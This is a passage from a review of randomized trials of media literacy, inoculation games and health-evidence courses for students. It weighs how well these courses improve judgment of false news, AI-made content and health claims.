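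The average also hid a difference between BJP supporters and other people in spotting false stories that favoured the ruling BJP. Among people who did not support the party, those who were trained spotted 0.28 more of these stories than those who were not. Among BJP supporters, trained people spotted 0.14 fewer than untrained people. Badrinathan suggests that an explicitly political lesson during an election may have stirred up party loyalty. A teacher could reasonably start with less partisan examples, though the trial did not test any.

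*Reducing Misinformation in a Polarized Context* (Gottlieb, Adida and Moussa, 2022) tested a four-minute digital literacy video on people aged 18 to 30 in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, while others watched a video about saving money. Two to six weeks later, 1,891 participants judged eight false and four true stories, and were about as accurate as if they had guessed. The digital literacy video had no effect on their accuracy or on their willingness to share false stories.

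The same experiment did find that two audio clips reduced willingness to share false stories by 0.12 to 0.15 SD, but neither clip taught detection skills. In one, a popular comedian credited his success to being positive and kind. In the other, people described good experiences with members of a rival social group, though that clip's effect could have been due to chance. Better detection can't prevent all sharing of false stories, because participants were willing to share 40% of them, including 18% that they believed were false.

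### From adults to classrooms

All these participants were adults, and there are reasons to expect both better and worse results in schools. Results might be better because teachers can make sure that students take in the tips. In the American trial, only 66% of those who received the tips could answer questions about them. Guess and colleagues estimate that belief in false headlines fell by 0.30 points in this group, compared with 0.20 points overall.

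But the tips seem to have worked in the United States by strengthening doubts people already had about implausible headlines. A 13-year-old who knows little about politics has fewer sound doubts to strengthen, and may apply the tips more mechanically. Amar and colleagues found a gain among 13- to 18-year-olds in Bihar, but it came from a four-session course, so it is poor evidence that a tip sheet would work.

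### Signs of AI-made content

Such lists can also cover AI-made content. In pictures, students might look for hands with too many fingers, garbled lettering or shadows that fall in different directions. In video, they might look for lips that don't match the words. In text, they might look for stock phrases and paragraphs of oddly even length.

These signs come from a particular generator's weaknesses, so they can disappear without anyone trying to deceive. Developers have good reason to fix flaws such as six-fingered hands, because ordinary customers don't want them.

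Suppose a class judges 100 pictures, 50 AI-made and 50 real photographs. Thirty of the AI pictures have a visible flaw, and so do two of the photographs, because of blur or an odd angle. Students who call every flawed picture AI-made and every other picture genuine get 78 right. With a newer generator, only five of the AI pictures have a flaw. Students who apply the same rule perfectly now get 53 right, which is hardly better than guessing. They also accept 45 AI pictures as genuine, up from 20. If the lesson made them confident, they may be worse calibrated than students who never took it.

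This argument is based on how the signs arise, because none of the trials above tested such a list. A useful trial would test students on content from a generator newer than any in the lesson and include plenty of genuine photographs and human writing.

Even detecting AI-made content perfectly would help students only a little in judging AI systems. A student who asks a chatbot a question already knows that the answer is AI-made and needs to know whether it is right. Knowing whether a picture is AI-made also doesn't establish whether the story it accompanies is true.

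### Labels instead of detection

If platforms mark AI-made content, students don't have to guess where it came from. China introduced labelling rules in March 2025, and they took effect that September. Between those dates, Chen, Lai and colleagues tested labels on 60 students aged 15 to 18 at a high school in Henan province (*See, trust, and interact*, 2026). Every student saw six replies that AI bots had posted on social media and six news posts with AI-made images.

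The researchers randomly assigned students to see no labels, short labels or more detailed ones. The short label on the news posts was "Image is AI-generated". In the detailed label, the researchers added that the AI had learned from a large number of images and asked readers to "carefully discern".

Short labels raised students' trust in the bots and their willingness to interact with them, but lowered their trust in the news posts. Detailed labels had no clear effect on trust in the bots and made students less willing to share the news posts. One student said in an interview that labelling can increase trust between AI and people, while another worried that AI-generated news exaggerates facts.

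Neither reaction shows better judgment. The bots' replies were no more reliable with a label than without one. Half of the news posts were real and half were fake, and Chen and colleagues found no quantitative evidence that this difference affected students' trust, so the labels may only have made students more suspicious of the posts in general. The labels did not improve AI literacy either. In the interviews, students tended to doubt labelled content too much and to mistake unlabelled AI content for human work. The second mistake could become more common if students learn to rely on labels that dishonest publishers leave off.

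The experiment was also very small, with only 54 usable questionnaires, or about 18 per group. A comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of roughly 0.65 SD. The researchers compared many outcomes, so a few apparent effects are likely due to chance. The experiment needs to be repeated with many more participants before schools or regulators rely on the results.

### What other trials have repeated

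Other experiments with adults have also found that tips and warnings can make people doubt accurate information. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* found that tips made Americans more doubtful of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. *Striking the balance between fake and real* found that media literacy warnings did not improve discernment overall and somewhat reduced belief in accurate information. The effects depended on how much people trusted the media beforehand.

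The benefits have been less consistent. Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024) reviewed nine randomized trials in poorer countries, including the Indian ones described above. Four found benefits, two found no effect and three had mixed results. Longer training did no better than brief tips or videos, although none of the programmes was as intensive as a course lasting several weeks. Four trials measured results both immediately and later, and only one found a lasting gain.

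*Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* directly compared teaching people warning signs with teaching them to consult outside sources, for example through lateral reading or reverse image search. It randomly assigned 1,336 people to different kinds of online lesson. Those who learned to look for cues in the content became more skeptical of both true and false news, while those who learned to consult outside sources believed more of the true news and less of the false.

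This suggests using a tip list to decide when to search. A student who noticed an odd web address would open a new tab and see what others say about the source before judging it. Badrinathan's training came close to this combination of tips and searching. It produced no average gain, but the test left little room for improvement.

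## Warning students about manipulation techniques

People who write false stories can easily fix an odd web address, but they can't as easily give up the methods that make the stories persuasive, such as stirring up anger or quoting a fake expert. Lessons about these manipulation techniques should therefore stay useful longer than a list of surface signs. Most of these lessons rest on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire proposed in the 1960s. The theory holds that exposure to a weakened form of a misleading argument helps people resist the full-strength version later, much as a vaccine protects against a disease.

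### How inoculation works

Suppose a teacher wants to prepare a class for fake experts. She first warns students that some people will try to mislead them about their health. She then shows a weakened example, in which a professor says teenagers don't need much sleep, but is identified in the caption as a teacher of medieval history. The example has to be weak because a convincing one might persuade students instead of preparing them. Next she explains the trick, which is that a title impresses people even when it has nothing to do with the subject. If the lesson works, students will recognise the same trick weeks later, when an actor in a white coat recommends a diet pill.

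Researchers also call this prebunking because it comes before people hear a falsehood, whereas debunking comes after. McGuire wanted to protect particular beliefs against particular arguments, but the newer programmes teach people to recognise manipulation techniques that turn up in false stories on any subject. Their developers are aiming for what they call a "broad-spectrum vaccine". This approach suits schools because teachers can't know which false stories their students will come across.

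The best-known programme is Bad News, a free browser game by the psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden that more than a million people have played. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, describes how it works. Players spread misinformation on an imitation of Twitter and try to gain followers and credibility. They earn rewards for six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling. The game encourages players who avoid these techniques to use them.

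A school can fit the game into one lesson. According to Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025), Swedish students played in pairs and then discussed the game as a class. Teachers asked what it was like to manipulate people, which of the six techniques the students had seen on social media, and who usually uses them.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, also developed five short inoculation videos about common techniques such as emotional manipulation. A platform can show these to far more people than will finish a game, but viewers don't have to make any choices.

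### Early results and Swedish classrooms

In the first test of the game Bad News, published in 2019, more than 14,000 online players rated the same posts before and after playing, and rated the false ones as less reliable afterward. A year later, Basol and colleagues compared Bad News players with people who had played Tetris, and reported that belief in false posts fell by 0.60 standard deviations more among the Bad News players. Their test contained 18 false posts and only three true ones. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* reports that researchers usually wrote the test posts themselves, and chose them because they used a technique from the game rather than because they were false.

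In *Bad News in the civics classroom*, Axelsson, Nygren and colleagues (2025) had 516 Swedish upper-secondary students play the game alone, in pairs or as a whole class, and found that they became better at recognising manipulation in social media posts. Students enjoyed the whole-class version most. But Nygren told Gross Hulth (2024), in *Computer game made students better at detecting fake news*, that adding competition doesn't necessarily mean students learn more.

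The size of the gain is unclear. Seabrooke and colleagues put it at 0.06 SD, while a later paper by Nygren gives 0.3 SD. The lower figure seems too low. The area under the curve (the chance that a student rates a random true item above a random false one) rose from 0.87 to 0.91. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.87 can't have an SD above about 0.34, so a rise of 0.04 must be at least about 0.12 SD. However, the study had no untaught group and students judged the same posts twice, so practice may explain some of the gain. The starting score of 0.87 also suggests that the posts were easy.

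Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, looked for lasting effects. At one Swedish school, 198 students in 15 classes played the game Bad News and 79 students in nine other classes did not. All of them rated three false tweets and one true one before the lesson and again three months after it. Relative to the comparison group, players' ratings of the false tweets changed by −0.18, 0.20 and 0.02 SD, an average of almost zero, and their ratings of the true tweet changed by −0.04 SD.

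This doesn't count as a failed replication, because the margins of error were around 0.3 SD and the game could have had a lasting effect as large as the one Nygren reports for the earlier study. Students also weren't tested straight after the lesson, so we can't tell whether a gain faded or never appeared. The school assigned the classes itself, and the researchers could not fully check that it did so at random.

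### Better judgment or more doubt

General suspicion would also reduce belief in false posts. To separate this from better judgment, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied signal detection theory to five earlier studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game. When the true and false items were comparable, players were no better at telling them apart after the game, but were more likely to call any item false.

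The table shows some of the results that Seabrooke and colleagues compiled, along with their own. Each figure compares the same people before and after playing Bad News.

| Test | Participants | Change in discrimination (SD) | Shift towards disbelief (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, 2019 | about 14,200 online players | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Basol and colleagues, 2020 | 198 adults, including the Tetris group | 0.09, could be chance | 0.47 |
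| Online test, 2022 | 1,216 online players | 0.02, could be chance | 0.37 |
| Iyengar and colleagues, 2023 | 1,002 adults from Indian universities | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Seabrooke and colleagues | 150 adults of Indian nationality | −0.04, could be chance | 0.10, could be chance |

Two of the tests do show better discrimination. But the true headlines in the 2019 test had been widely covered in the news, and players already rated them near the top of the scale before the game. If players had begun to distrust less familiar true stories, this test could hardly have detected it.

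The Indian result from 2023 is harder to dismiss. All participants judged the same set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test but reversed the order for half of their participants. They found no gain, although their sample was large enough to detect one of 0.30 SD. But the participants who saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve either, so easier headlines can't fully explain the earlier result.

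*Gamified Inoculation Against Misinformation in India* (Harjani, Basol and colleagues, 2023) reports another randomized trial in India, this time with the game's own developers among the researchers. It also found no effect, using an inoculation game adapted for the country. *Adopt a cultural-historical perspective to adapt misinformation interventions* (Panizza, 2025) notes that the sample was large and suggests that such games may work differently where fewer people can read. The adaptation could also be at fault, so the trial is weaker evidence about the original Bad News.

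*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest independent test. Four teams of psychology students in Canada each repeated the Tetris experiment, with 353 undergraduates in total and eight true tweets instead of three. In all four teams, belief in false tweets fell among Bad News players, as the developers had reported. But belief in true tweets fell almost as much, by 0.51 SD compared with 0.58 for the false ones, and players' ability to tell true tweets from false ones did not change. The game mostly made players more suspicious of tweets in general.

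Seabrooke and colleagues suggest several reasons why the game might not help players tell true news from false. Players spend their time on falsehoods and get little practice in recognising true news. Some of the techniques also appear in honest reporting. For example, reputable newspapers can be polarising too. People also judge many headlines reasonably well by intuition, and explicit rules may not improve on that.

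The inoculation researchers replied with the much larger analysis by Simchon and colleagues, which covered 33 experiments with games and videos and 37,025 participants. It found that participants got better at telling false items from true ones without becoming more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, praises the open data and the preregistered analysis, and is now more inclined to think inoculation works. But he points out that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them doesn't correct it.

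The developers' habit of writing their own test posts could be such a flaw. A player who has learned six techniques may get better at telling posts written to contain them from posts written to avoid them, but the difference is less clear in real news. Even on tests of manipulation, the videos have had uneven results. When Mikey Biddlestone tested three newer ones on 1,583 people, all three helped viewers detect manipulative content, but only the one about polarisation made them better at telling it from other content.

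An earlier review by Lu and colleagues (2023), *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, also supported inoculation. It combined 42 studies, but only 12 reported discernment, 35 measured results immediately afterwards, and most participants were adults. Seabrooke and colleagues checked the studies that appear in both this review and the 2023 re-analysis, and found that the review's own results for those studies also mostly show lower belief in real news. Altay and Pfänder have planned an independent re-analysis of individual participants' answers that separates discrimination from suspicion. Until someone outside the original group finds the same gains, it's safer for schools to assume that the games on their own mainly add doubt.

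### Feedback and reminders

If players learn too little about true news, practising on it may help. Leder and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation*, had players of Bad News and a similar game, Harmony Square, judge items and then told them whether they were right. Players who got this feedback were better at telling real news from misinformation than those who only played, mainly because they recognised more of the real news. In the Bad News experiments that Seabrooke and colleagues list, players with feedback improved by 0.06 to 0.19 SD, which the critics call negligible. In the experiment with the largest gain, players also became slightly less suspicious, which is unusual for this kind of lesson.

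*Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023) tested the critics' own alternative, in which people practised on examples of true and false news instead of having manipulation techniques explained to them. Among 282 American adults, neither this training nor Bad News clearly improved the ability to tell true news from false, compared with no training.

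Reminders address another weakness of the training, that its effect fades. For *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens and colleagues (2025) designed a five-minute version of Bad News in which players choose three techniques to revise and use them in a new scenario. Neuroscience News reports that such reminders prolong the effect, and that the strength of the effect depends on how well people remember the original training. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* cautions that the study of the game was smaller than planned because many participants dropped out.

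Teachers regularly revise material with their classes, so they could easily add a five-minute reminder. But the researchers measured the game's success by how people rated posts that used a manipulation technique. If the game had mainly made people more suspicious of posts in general, a reminder could prolong that suspicion and still appear to work.

### Three videos in Italian classrooms

The Italian trial by Martini and colleagues is the largest test of inoculation in schools described here, and also compared inoculation with two other approaches. The researchers randomly assigned 100 classes of students, aged 16 on average, to watch one of three videos or to take the test before seeing any video.

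The inoculation video covered five techniques, almost the same ones as in Bad News, and explained each with made-up examples. The lateral reading video showed one of the researchers checking a report about polar bears in a live browser. The third video was about cognitive biases, the mental shortcuts that can mislead people. Two examples are confirmation bias, the tendency to favour claims that fit what we already believe, and the illusion of truth, which makes a claim seem truer after we hear it several times. Students had time to answer questions about the examples.

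Everyone then used their phones to rate three posts, drawn at random from a set of 16, on a scale from "completely invalid" to "completely valid". The posts looked like Instagram posts and contained claims that the researchers had found online. One said that the Black Death had left a lasting mark on Europeans' DNA. Half of the 16 had good scientific support and half were false or misleading.

None of the videos improved accuracy. On the statistical model's scale, where zero means no effect, the estimates were −0.02 for the video on cognitive biases and 0.03 for each of the other two.

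The untaught students' answers help to explain this, because they show that these students most needed help recognising good science. They rated 77% of the invalid posts as invalid, but only 32% of the valid posts as valid. Given 100 posts, half of them valid, they would accept about 28 as valid and judge about 55 correctly.

The inoculation video had the opposite effect, making students more accurate on invalid posts and less accurate on valid ones by nearly equal amounts. Relative to the untaught students' scores, this is roughly a rise from 77% to 81% on invalid posts and a fall from 32% to 27% on valid ones.

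The extra suspicion may not have lasted. The researchers could no longer detect it one to four weeks later, but by then the comparison classes had also seen a video, so there was no untaught group to compare with.

The lateral reading video did not change average accuracy either, but more students searched for other sources after seeing it, and those who said they had searched were more accurate. The researchers conclude that the video helped a small group indirectly. That is plausible, but students chose whether to search, and those who did may already have been more careful or more interested in science. Leaving the test to open other pages is also more awkward on a phone than on a laptop.

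There is little other evidence for lessons on cognitive biases. Martini and colleagues cite research in which people who had learned about confirmation bias accepted fewer false headlines, but general suspicion of headlines could also produce that result. Knowing about a bias can give students a reason to check a post, but it doesn't tell them whether the post is true, so they also need to know how to check.

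Across the classes, 23% of students failed at least one of three simple attention checks, such as recalling an example from the video. Leaving these students out did not change the result, so inattention alone can't explain it. Students who watched the lateral reading video in groups of fewer than 25 scored somewhat higher than those in larger groups, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the smaller groups were no more attentive.

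Other features of the trial limit how far the result applies. Three posts are too few to measure any one student's skill, although the averages are fairly precise because each video had more than 500 viewers. A greater concern is that the evidence on students' trust in valid posts comes from only eight posts, all about science. The researchers chose sources that few students knew, which probably made students more doubtful than they would be in their own feeds. The sample also included only schools whose teachers had answered an email offering the lessons. Finally, students only watched the videos, so the trial didn't test the same content with practice and feedback.

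### Alarming examples of AI errors

A first lesson on AI can easily take the same form as inoculation. The teacher warns that chatbots make things up, shows an invented court case and a dangerous recipe, and explains how such errors arise. Students have then seen several wrong answers and perhaps no correct ones. If they react as the Italian students did, they will later reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

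This is an inference from lessons about news and science posts, but a later section describes some evidence of people under-relying on AI after reading a text about it. The harm could be greater with a chatbot that is usually right than with the Italian posts, half of which were invalid, because students would have many more correct answers to reject.

Manipulation techniques are also a poor guide to most chatbot errors. A chatbot can get a date wrong without stirring up anger or inventing a conspiracy, so a student who checks its answer for the six techniques will find nothing wrong. The techniques are more useful when somebody uses AI to write propaganda, because that person wants to manipulate the reader.

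A better lesson would include correct answers that look doubtful as well as wrong ones that look fine, and would tell students after each judgment whether they were right. Experiments with Bad News suggest that this feedback would mostly help students recognise what they can trust.

### A Romanian course on AI-made content

One small study applied inoculation directly to AI. *Fostering Critical Thinking Toward AI-Generated Content in Middle School Students* (Ignat, 2026) tested five weekly 50-minute lessons with seventh-graders in Arad, Romania. Students learned how language models work and how they come to generate made-up facts. They analysed manipulated AI content and wrote counter-arguments in pairs, then practised spotting signs of AI in text and pictures. In the last lesson, they wrote a personal guide to responsible behaviour online.

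The taught group's average score on a questionnaire about critical thinking towards AI content rose from 54 to 69, on a scale from 20 to 100, while the comparison group's stayed at about 54. Ignat reports this as a gain of 1.86 standard deviations. Nygren and Efimova write that no educational programme against misinformation had exceeded 0.7.

The number of students is uncertain. The paper gives a total of 275, with 138 in the taught group, but also describes each group as a single class. Its statistical tests fit groups of 40, and the discussion mentions a sample of 80. With only one class in each group, any other difference between the classes, such as the teacher, could have affected the result, however many students each class had.

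The questionnaire is a bigger reason for caution. Students rated how far they agreed with statements about their own habits, such as checking a chatbot's information against other sources before using it for school. After five lessons on why they should do this, they knew which answer the teacher hoped for. A gain of 15 points may show that they had learned that answer rather than that they check anything at home.

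Ignat also tested students by having them sort ten texts and pictures into AI-made and human-made. The taught group went from 51% to 69% correct, nearly two more items out of ten, while the comparison group barely changed. This is better evidence because half the items were human-made, so a student who called everything AI-made would have scored only 50%.

But Ignat's reported effect of 1.65 SD on this test looks inflated. If students guessed on all ten items, their scores should have an SD of about 16 percentage points, but the reported SD before the lessons was only 11. An SD that low is possible if nearly all students got the same items right and the same items wrong. With an SD of 16, the same gain would be about 1.1 SD. Students also took the test straight after the course. Its material came from ChatGPT-4o and Midjourney v6, and newer systems' output may lack the signs that students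 had practised spotting.

Neither test asked students to judge whether an AI system's answer was correct. The questionnaire gave more points for a sceptical attitude, so a student who had come to distrust every chatbot answer could have scored very well.

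## Rules for weighing evidence: the Informed Health Choices trials

Many false claims involve no manipulation. Suppose a student's aunt, who means well and has nothing to sell, says that ginger tea cured her cough. To decide whether the tea works, the student has to judge the evidence itself, because looking up the aunt or checking her words for manipulation techniques won't help.

A course called Informed Health Choices teaches rules for weighing evidence. Researchers from Uganda, Norway and several other countries developed it for claims about treatments, which they define as anything people do to maintain or improve their health, from having an operation to drinking tea. Their full list has 49 rules, which they call key concepts, and each version of the course covers about ten of them.

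### Four of the rules

One rule is to ask what a claim is based on. The aunt's claim is based on her own experience, which is weak evidence because most coughs clear up without treatment. Students also learn not to trust a treatment just because many people use it, it is new or expensive, or an expert recommends it.

Another rule is to look for a fair comparison. A teacher could ask the class how to find out whether the tea works. They would need some people with coughs to drink it and others to go without. If people choose for themselves, those with mild coughs may prefer tea while those with bad coughs go to a doctor, and the tea will seem more effective than it is. Drawing lots to decide who drinks the tea makes the two groups similar at the start.

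The comparison must also be large enough. Suppose the tea does nothing and half of all coughs clear up within a week. With four people in each group, the tea drinkers will have at least two more recoveries than the others about one time in seven, by luck alone. With 100 people in each group, a proportionally equal lead of 50 recoveries would almost never happen by luck.

Finally, students should weigh possible harms and costs against the benefits. Ginger tea is cheap and fairly harmless, but someone who relies on it for weeks may put off seeing a doctor about tuberculosis.

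*Do studies of interventions to improve laypeople's critical thinking about health choices* (Oxman, Cusack and colleagues, 2026) explains that claims without a fair comparison behind them are not necessarily wrong, but that people don't have enough reason to believe them. The claim about the tea should therefore be judged "unproven" rather than "false". A student who understands this difference has learned something better than general suspicion, although most of the rules are still warnings against believing claims too easily.

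### Primary schools in Uganda

The first large trial took place in central Uganda in 2016. The researchers invited a random sample of schools, and 120 agreed to take part. They randomly assigned 60 to teach the course to their fifth-year classes and 60 to carry on as usual. Most children in these classes were 10 to 12 years old. Teachers attended a two-day workshop and then taught nine weekly lessons of 80 minutes. The children read a comic about two characters, John and Julie, did exercises and discussed examples.

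At the end of the term, 10,183 children took a test of 24 multiple-choice questions, two for each of the 12 rules in the course. The Lancet published the results as *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (2017). Children who took the course got 62% of the questions right on average. Those who didn't got 43%, hardly more than the 39% expected from guessing. The pass mark was 13 correct answers, and 69% of the children who took the course reached it, compared with 27% of the others.

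Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020) gave the same test a year later, in a follow-up also called *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*. Scores had risen in both groups, to 69% among the taught children and 53% among the untaught. Because the untaught children had improved more, the adjusted difference between the groups fell from 20.0 to 16.7 percentage points (from about five questions to four), or from roughly 1.2 to 0.95 SD. But the gap widened in the share of children who got at least 20 questions right, which rose from 19% to 29% in the taught group and from 1% to 5% in the untaught group.

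The researchers could not explain why the untaught children caught up. They considered practice from the first test, growing older and better reading, but found none of these convincing. After adjustment, Nsangi and colleagues put the taught group's lead in pass rates at 39.5 percentage points. The unadjusted difference is about 29 points, since 80.1% of the taught children and 51.5% of the untaught ones passed. The larger figure comes from converting an odds ratio, and implies that only about 41% of untaught children passed.

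Many children also missed the second test, which only 62% of those enrolled in the taught schools and 45% in the untaught schools took. The rate was probably higher in the taught schools because teachers who had given the lessons tried harder to gather their old classes. Nsangi and colleagues calculated a worst case by dropping the highest-scoring taught children until the two groups had equal response rates, and the taught group still led by 6.4 points. The children had clearly retained something, but the size of the effect is less certain than the narrow margin of error around 16.7 suggests.

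### Secondary schools in three countries

The team then wrote a shorter course for lower secondary schools and tested it in Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda in 2022. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* (2023) pooled the three trials. The researchers chose the outcomes and the method of analysis before they knew any results, so they could not later pick whichever measure looked best. Few school courses on judging information have been tested repeatedly with such careful planning.

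The course covered nine rules in ten lessons of 40 minutes. Teachers had two or three days of training and used digital lesson plans, and students received no textbook. The new test had 18 questions with three possible answers each. Students needed nine correct answers to pass, and about 11% of students who guessed every answer would pass.

In Rwanda, Mugisha, Nyirazinyoye and colleagues randomly assigned 84 schools, half of them to teach the course (*Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*). Untaught students averaged 34% on the test, about what guessing would give. Only 4.5% of them correctly answered both questions on the rule that we need comparisons to know whether a treatment works. Guessing would have given 11%, so these students tended to hold the wrong idea. Of the taught students, 40% got both questions right.

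The table shows the share of students who passed, with leads adjusted for differences between the schools. The figures for a year later come from *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024).

| Country | Schools | Taught students who passed | Lead over untaught students | Lead a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 80 | 62% | 27 points | 21 points |
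| Uganda | 80 | 55% | 33 points | between 21 and 32 points |
| Rwanda | 84 | 58% | 37 points | 32 points |
| All three | 244 | 58% | 33 points | 26 points |

The course clearly worked in all three countries, so the result replicated twice by the standard set out earlier. The effect was smaller after a year but still present. Chesire and colleagues report that students retained 88% of what they had learned, but this figure is based only on the taught students' own earlier scores. Untaught students improved a little over the year, so the taught students' lead in pass rates shrank by nearly a quarter. Their lead in average scores fell from 17.5 to 12.3 points, or from about three questions to two, and the remaining lead was roughly 0.6 SD.

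Students seem to have remembered the rule against assuming that treatments have large, dramatic effects about as well as the other rules. Chesire and colleagues report that students retained only half of what they had learned about it, but this looks like a mistake. The calculation uses 21.3% as the share of taught students who answered both questions correctly after a year, but the paper's own count, 1,270 out of 4,324, is 29.4%. With that figure, retention is about 89%.

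About 27% of the students missed the second test, but the numbers were similar in taught and untaught schools, and the taught students' average score was still 11.1 points higher in a worst-case calculation. More disappointingly, 47% of the taught students failed the test a year later. Students who read English poorly gained less from the course, perhaps partly because the test was in written English, while the lessons needed little reading.

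### Use outside the test

The test closely matched the lessons. The team wrote the course and the test together, with two questions for each rule taught, and control schools did not cover these rules. Mugisha and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the effect with results on reading or mathematics tests. An effect of 0.6 or 1.2 SD on such a test is good evidence that students learned the rules, but not that they use them.

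The Ugandan primary lessons left out the rule that a change after a treatment need not be caused by the treatment, but the test included two questions about it. A year later, 36% of taught children and 27% of untaught children answered both correctly. This might be transfer, meaning that students applied what they learned to material or situations the lessons did not cover. But the rule is closely related to the one about personal experience, which the children had studied. Taught children were also better readers on average, which would help them with any question.

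In a harder test of transfer a year after the secondary course, Chesire and colleagues asked ten students from each school to recall a health claim they had come across in the past week and assess it. Of the taught students, 23% correctly identified the treatment, the claimed effect and the basis for the claim, and also judged its reliability correctly, compared with 12% of the untaught students. The researchers had not validated their marking scheme for these answers.

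The course did not clearly change how students made decisions. The researchers asked students who had correctly identified the basis of their claim whether they would follow the advice, and why. Among taught students, 84% gave personal experience as a reason, compared with 90% of untaught students, a difference that could be due to chance. The course had taught that personal experience is a weak basis for such claims, but even right after the course, only 49% of all taught students answered both test questions on that rule correctly.

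The effects on the Ugandan children's self-reported behaviour were similarly modest. Taught children said they noticed health claims more often, but they were not clearly more likely to have thought about what the latest one was based on. Right after the course, more taught than untaught children said they would find out whether a claim was based on research, but a year later that difference had almost disappeared. Nobody observed what students did the next time they were ill. National exam scores were about the same in both groups, although some schools did not supply them.

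Some of the apparent improvement could also come from children becoming more suspicious of all claims. Nsangi and colleagues asked children what the last claim they had heard was based on and how sure they were that it was true, then counted how often the two answers were consistent. Taught children scored 7.6 points higher. But "not very sure, because the reason behind the claim was not good" counted as consistent whether the claim was based on personal experience, an expert or a research study. A child who gave that answer about every claim would have scored very well. The trials also did not report discernment, so it's unclear how readily students would accept a well-supported claim.

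A new American project could help show whether such teaching changes behaviour. Lombard, in *Having the tools to spot misinformation could help adolescents make sense*, describes a University of Michigan curriculum for grades 9 to 12 that covers biased sources, the difference between correlation and causation, and whether a study's findings apply to other people. One aim is for students to base everyday health decisions on evidence instead of personal experience, something the African students mostly did not do. The researchers were still testing the curriculum in July 2026, according to a University of Michigan Alumni Association notice with the same title (2026), and have not announced results.

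### Harm from the lessons

In the first Ugandan trial, the researchers gave teachers journals to record any problems, and the teachers reported no harm. In the secondary school trials, they asked about specific kinds of harm and found several. About half of the teachers had seen students relying on false claims that the lessons had used as bad examples. Around 18% of students found the lessons stressful.

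*Participants' experiences of potential adverse effects of an intervention* (Oxman, Chesire and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from interviews and classroom observations. The course used the claim that toothpaste cures pimples as an example of an unreliable claim, but one student went home and tried it. Another student used to put burns in cold water, which is sensible first aid, but said the lessons had taught that flour or egg yolk would heal them. The course materials did not contain that claim. A third reversed a rule and concluded that a charcoal remedy was worth taking if many people recommended it.

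The illusion of truth described earlier may explain why some students believed the bad examples. Teachers can reduce the risk by repeating that the example is unreliable and returning to the rule it illustrates. The same problem could arise in any lesson that uses false examples, including the inoculation lessons. A test on new examples would not show whether students had come to believe the ones used in the lesson.

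Students also came into conflict with adults. One said her mother sometimes beat her for refusing traditional herbs. Most students reported challenging parents and teachers because of the lessons, and Chesire and colleagues suggest teaching students to question claims without confrontation. Other students worried that they might now refuse a medicine that would help them. One teacher said students had asked whether they should really take the painkillers a hospital had prescribed.

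The interviews show what can go wrong, but not how often. The surveys give some numbers, but the researchers asked about harm only in the taught schools, so nobody knows how many untaught students were just as stressed or also put toothpaste on their pimples. Even so, this team has studied harms more thoroughly than most. In the 2026 review, Oxman and colleagues examined 35 reports on teaching the public to think critically about health choices, and found that only one, a study of a website for adults, had measured a possible harm against a comparison group. Other trials may mention no harm because the researchers didn't ask about it.

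### Results from other teams

The group that designed the course also ran all the large trials of it. Different researchers led the work in each country, and two people who had no part in the trials assessed the quality of the evidence. But the three secondary trials used the same lessons, test and training plan, so a weakness in any of these would affect all three trials.

Other groups have begun to adapt the materials. *Piloting the informed health choices resources in Barcelona primary schools* reports a small pilot in Spain. Students and teachers liked the lessons, but Samso concludes in a presentation of the pilot that the materials need changes to get classes to participate more. Alderighi, Rasoini and colleagues (2022) describe a pilot in one Florence primary school in *Feasibility of contextualizing the Informed Health Choices learning resources in Italy*. Pilots like these can show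 that a school can run the course, but not how much students gain from it.

Oxman and colleagues' review also lists a later comparison of taught and untaught children in Italy and a randomized trial with Australian adolescents. The review covers only harms, so it doesn't show whether either programme worked. The evidence for the course is therefore strong, but it comes from one team in three neighbouring countries, where untaught students knew almost none of the rules. Students who already learn about experiments in science lessons may gain less.

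### Claims about machines

Chesire and colleagues argue that most of the rules also apply outside health, for example to educational and environmental programmes. The rules of fair comparison apply most directly to AI systems. If a company says its chatbot raises grades, students can ask whether anyone compared similar classes with and without it, how many took part, and whether those who used it learned less of something else. The warning about popularity also applies, since having millions of users doesn't prove that a product teaches anything. No trial has tested whether students who learn the rules through health examples would ask these questions about AI.

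Other rules depend partly on how medicine works. Treatments rarely have dramatic effects, and a new drug is often no better than an old one, so it makes sense to expect little until a trial shows otherwise. Software can improve much faster. Being newer doesn't prove that a chatbot is better than the one it replaces, but it often is, and a student who expects no difference will often underestimate it.

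Personal experience can also be better evidence about machines than about treatments. One recovery after drinking ginger tea is almost no evidence that the tea cures coughs, because most coughs clear up anyway. But if a student writes a new equation and a chatbot solves it correctly, that is good evidence that the chatbot can solve equations of that kind. The student would have to try many more to learn how often it gets them right.

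## Length of the course, the teacher and the setting

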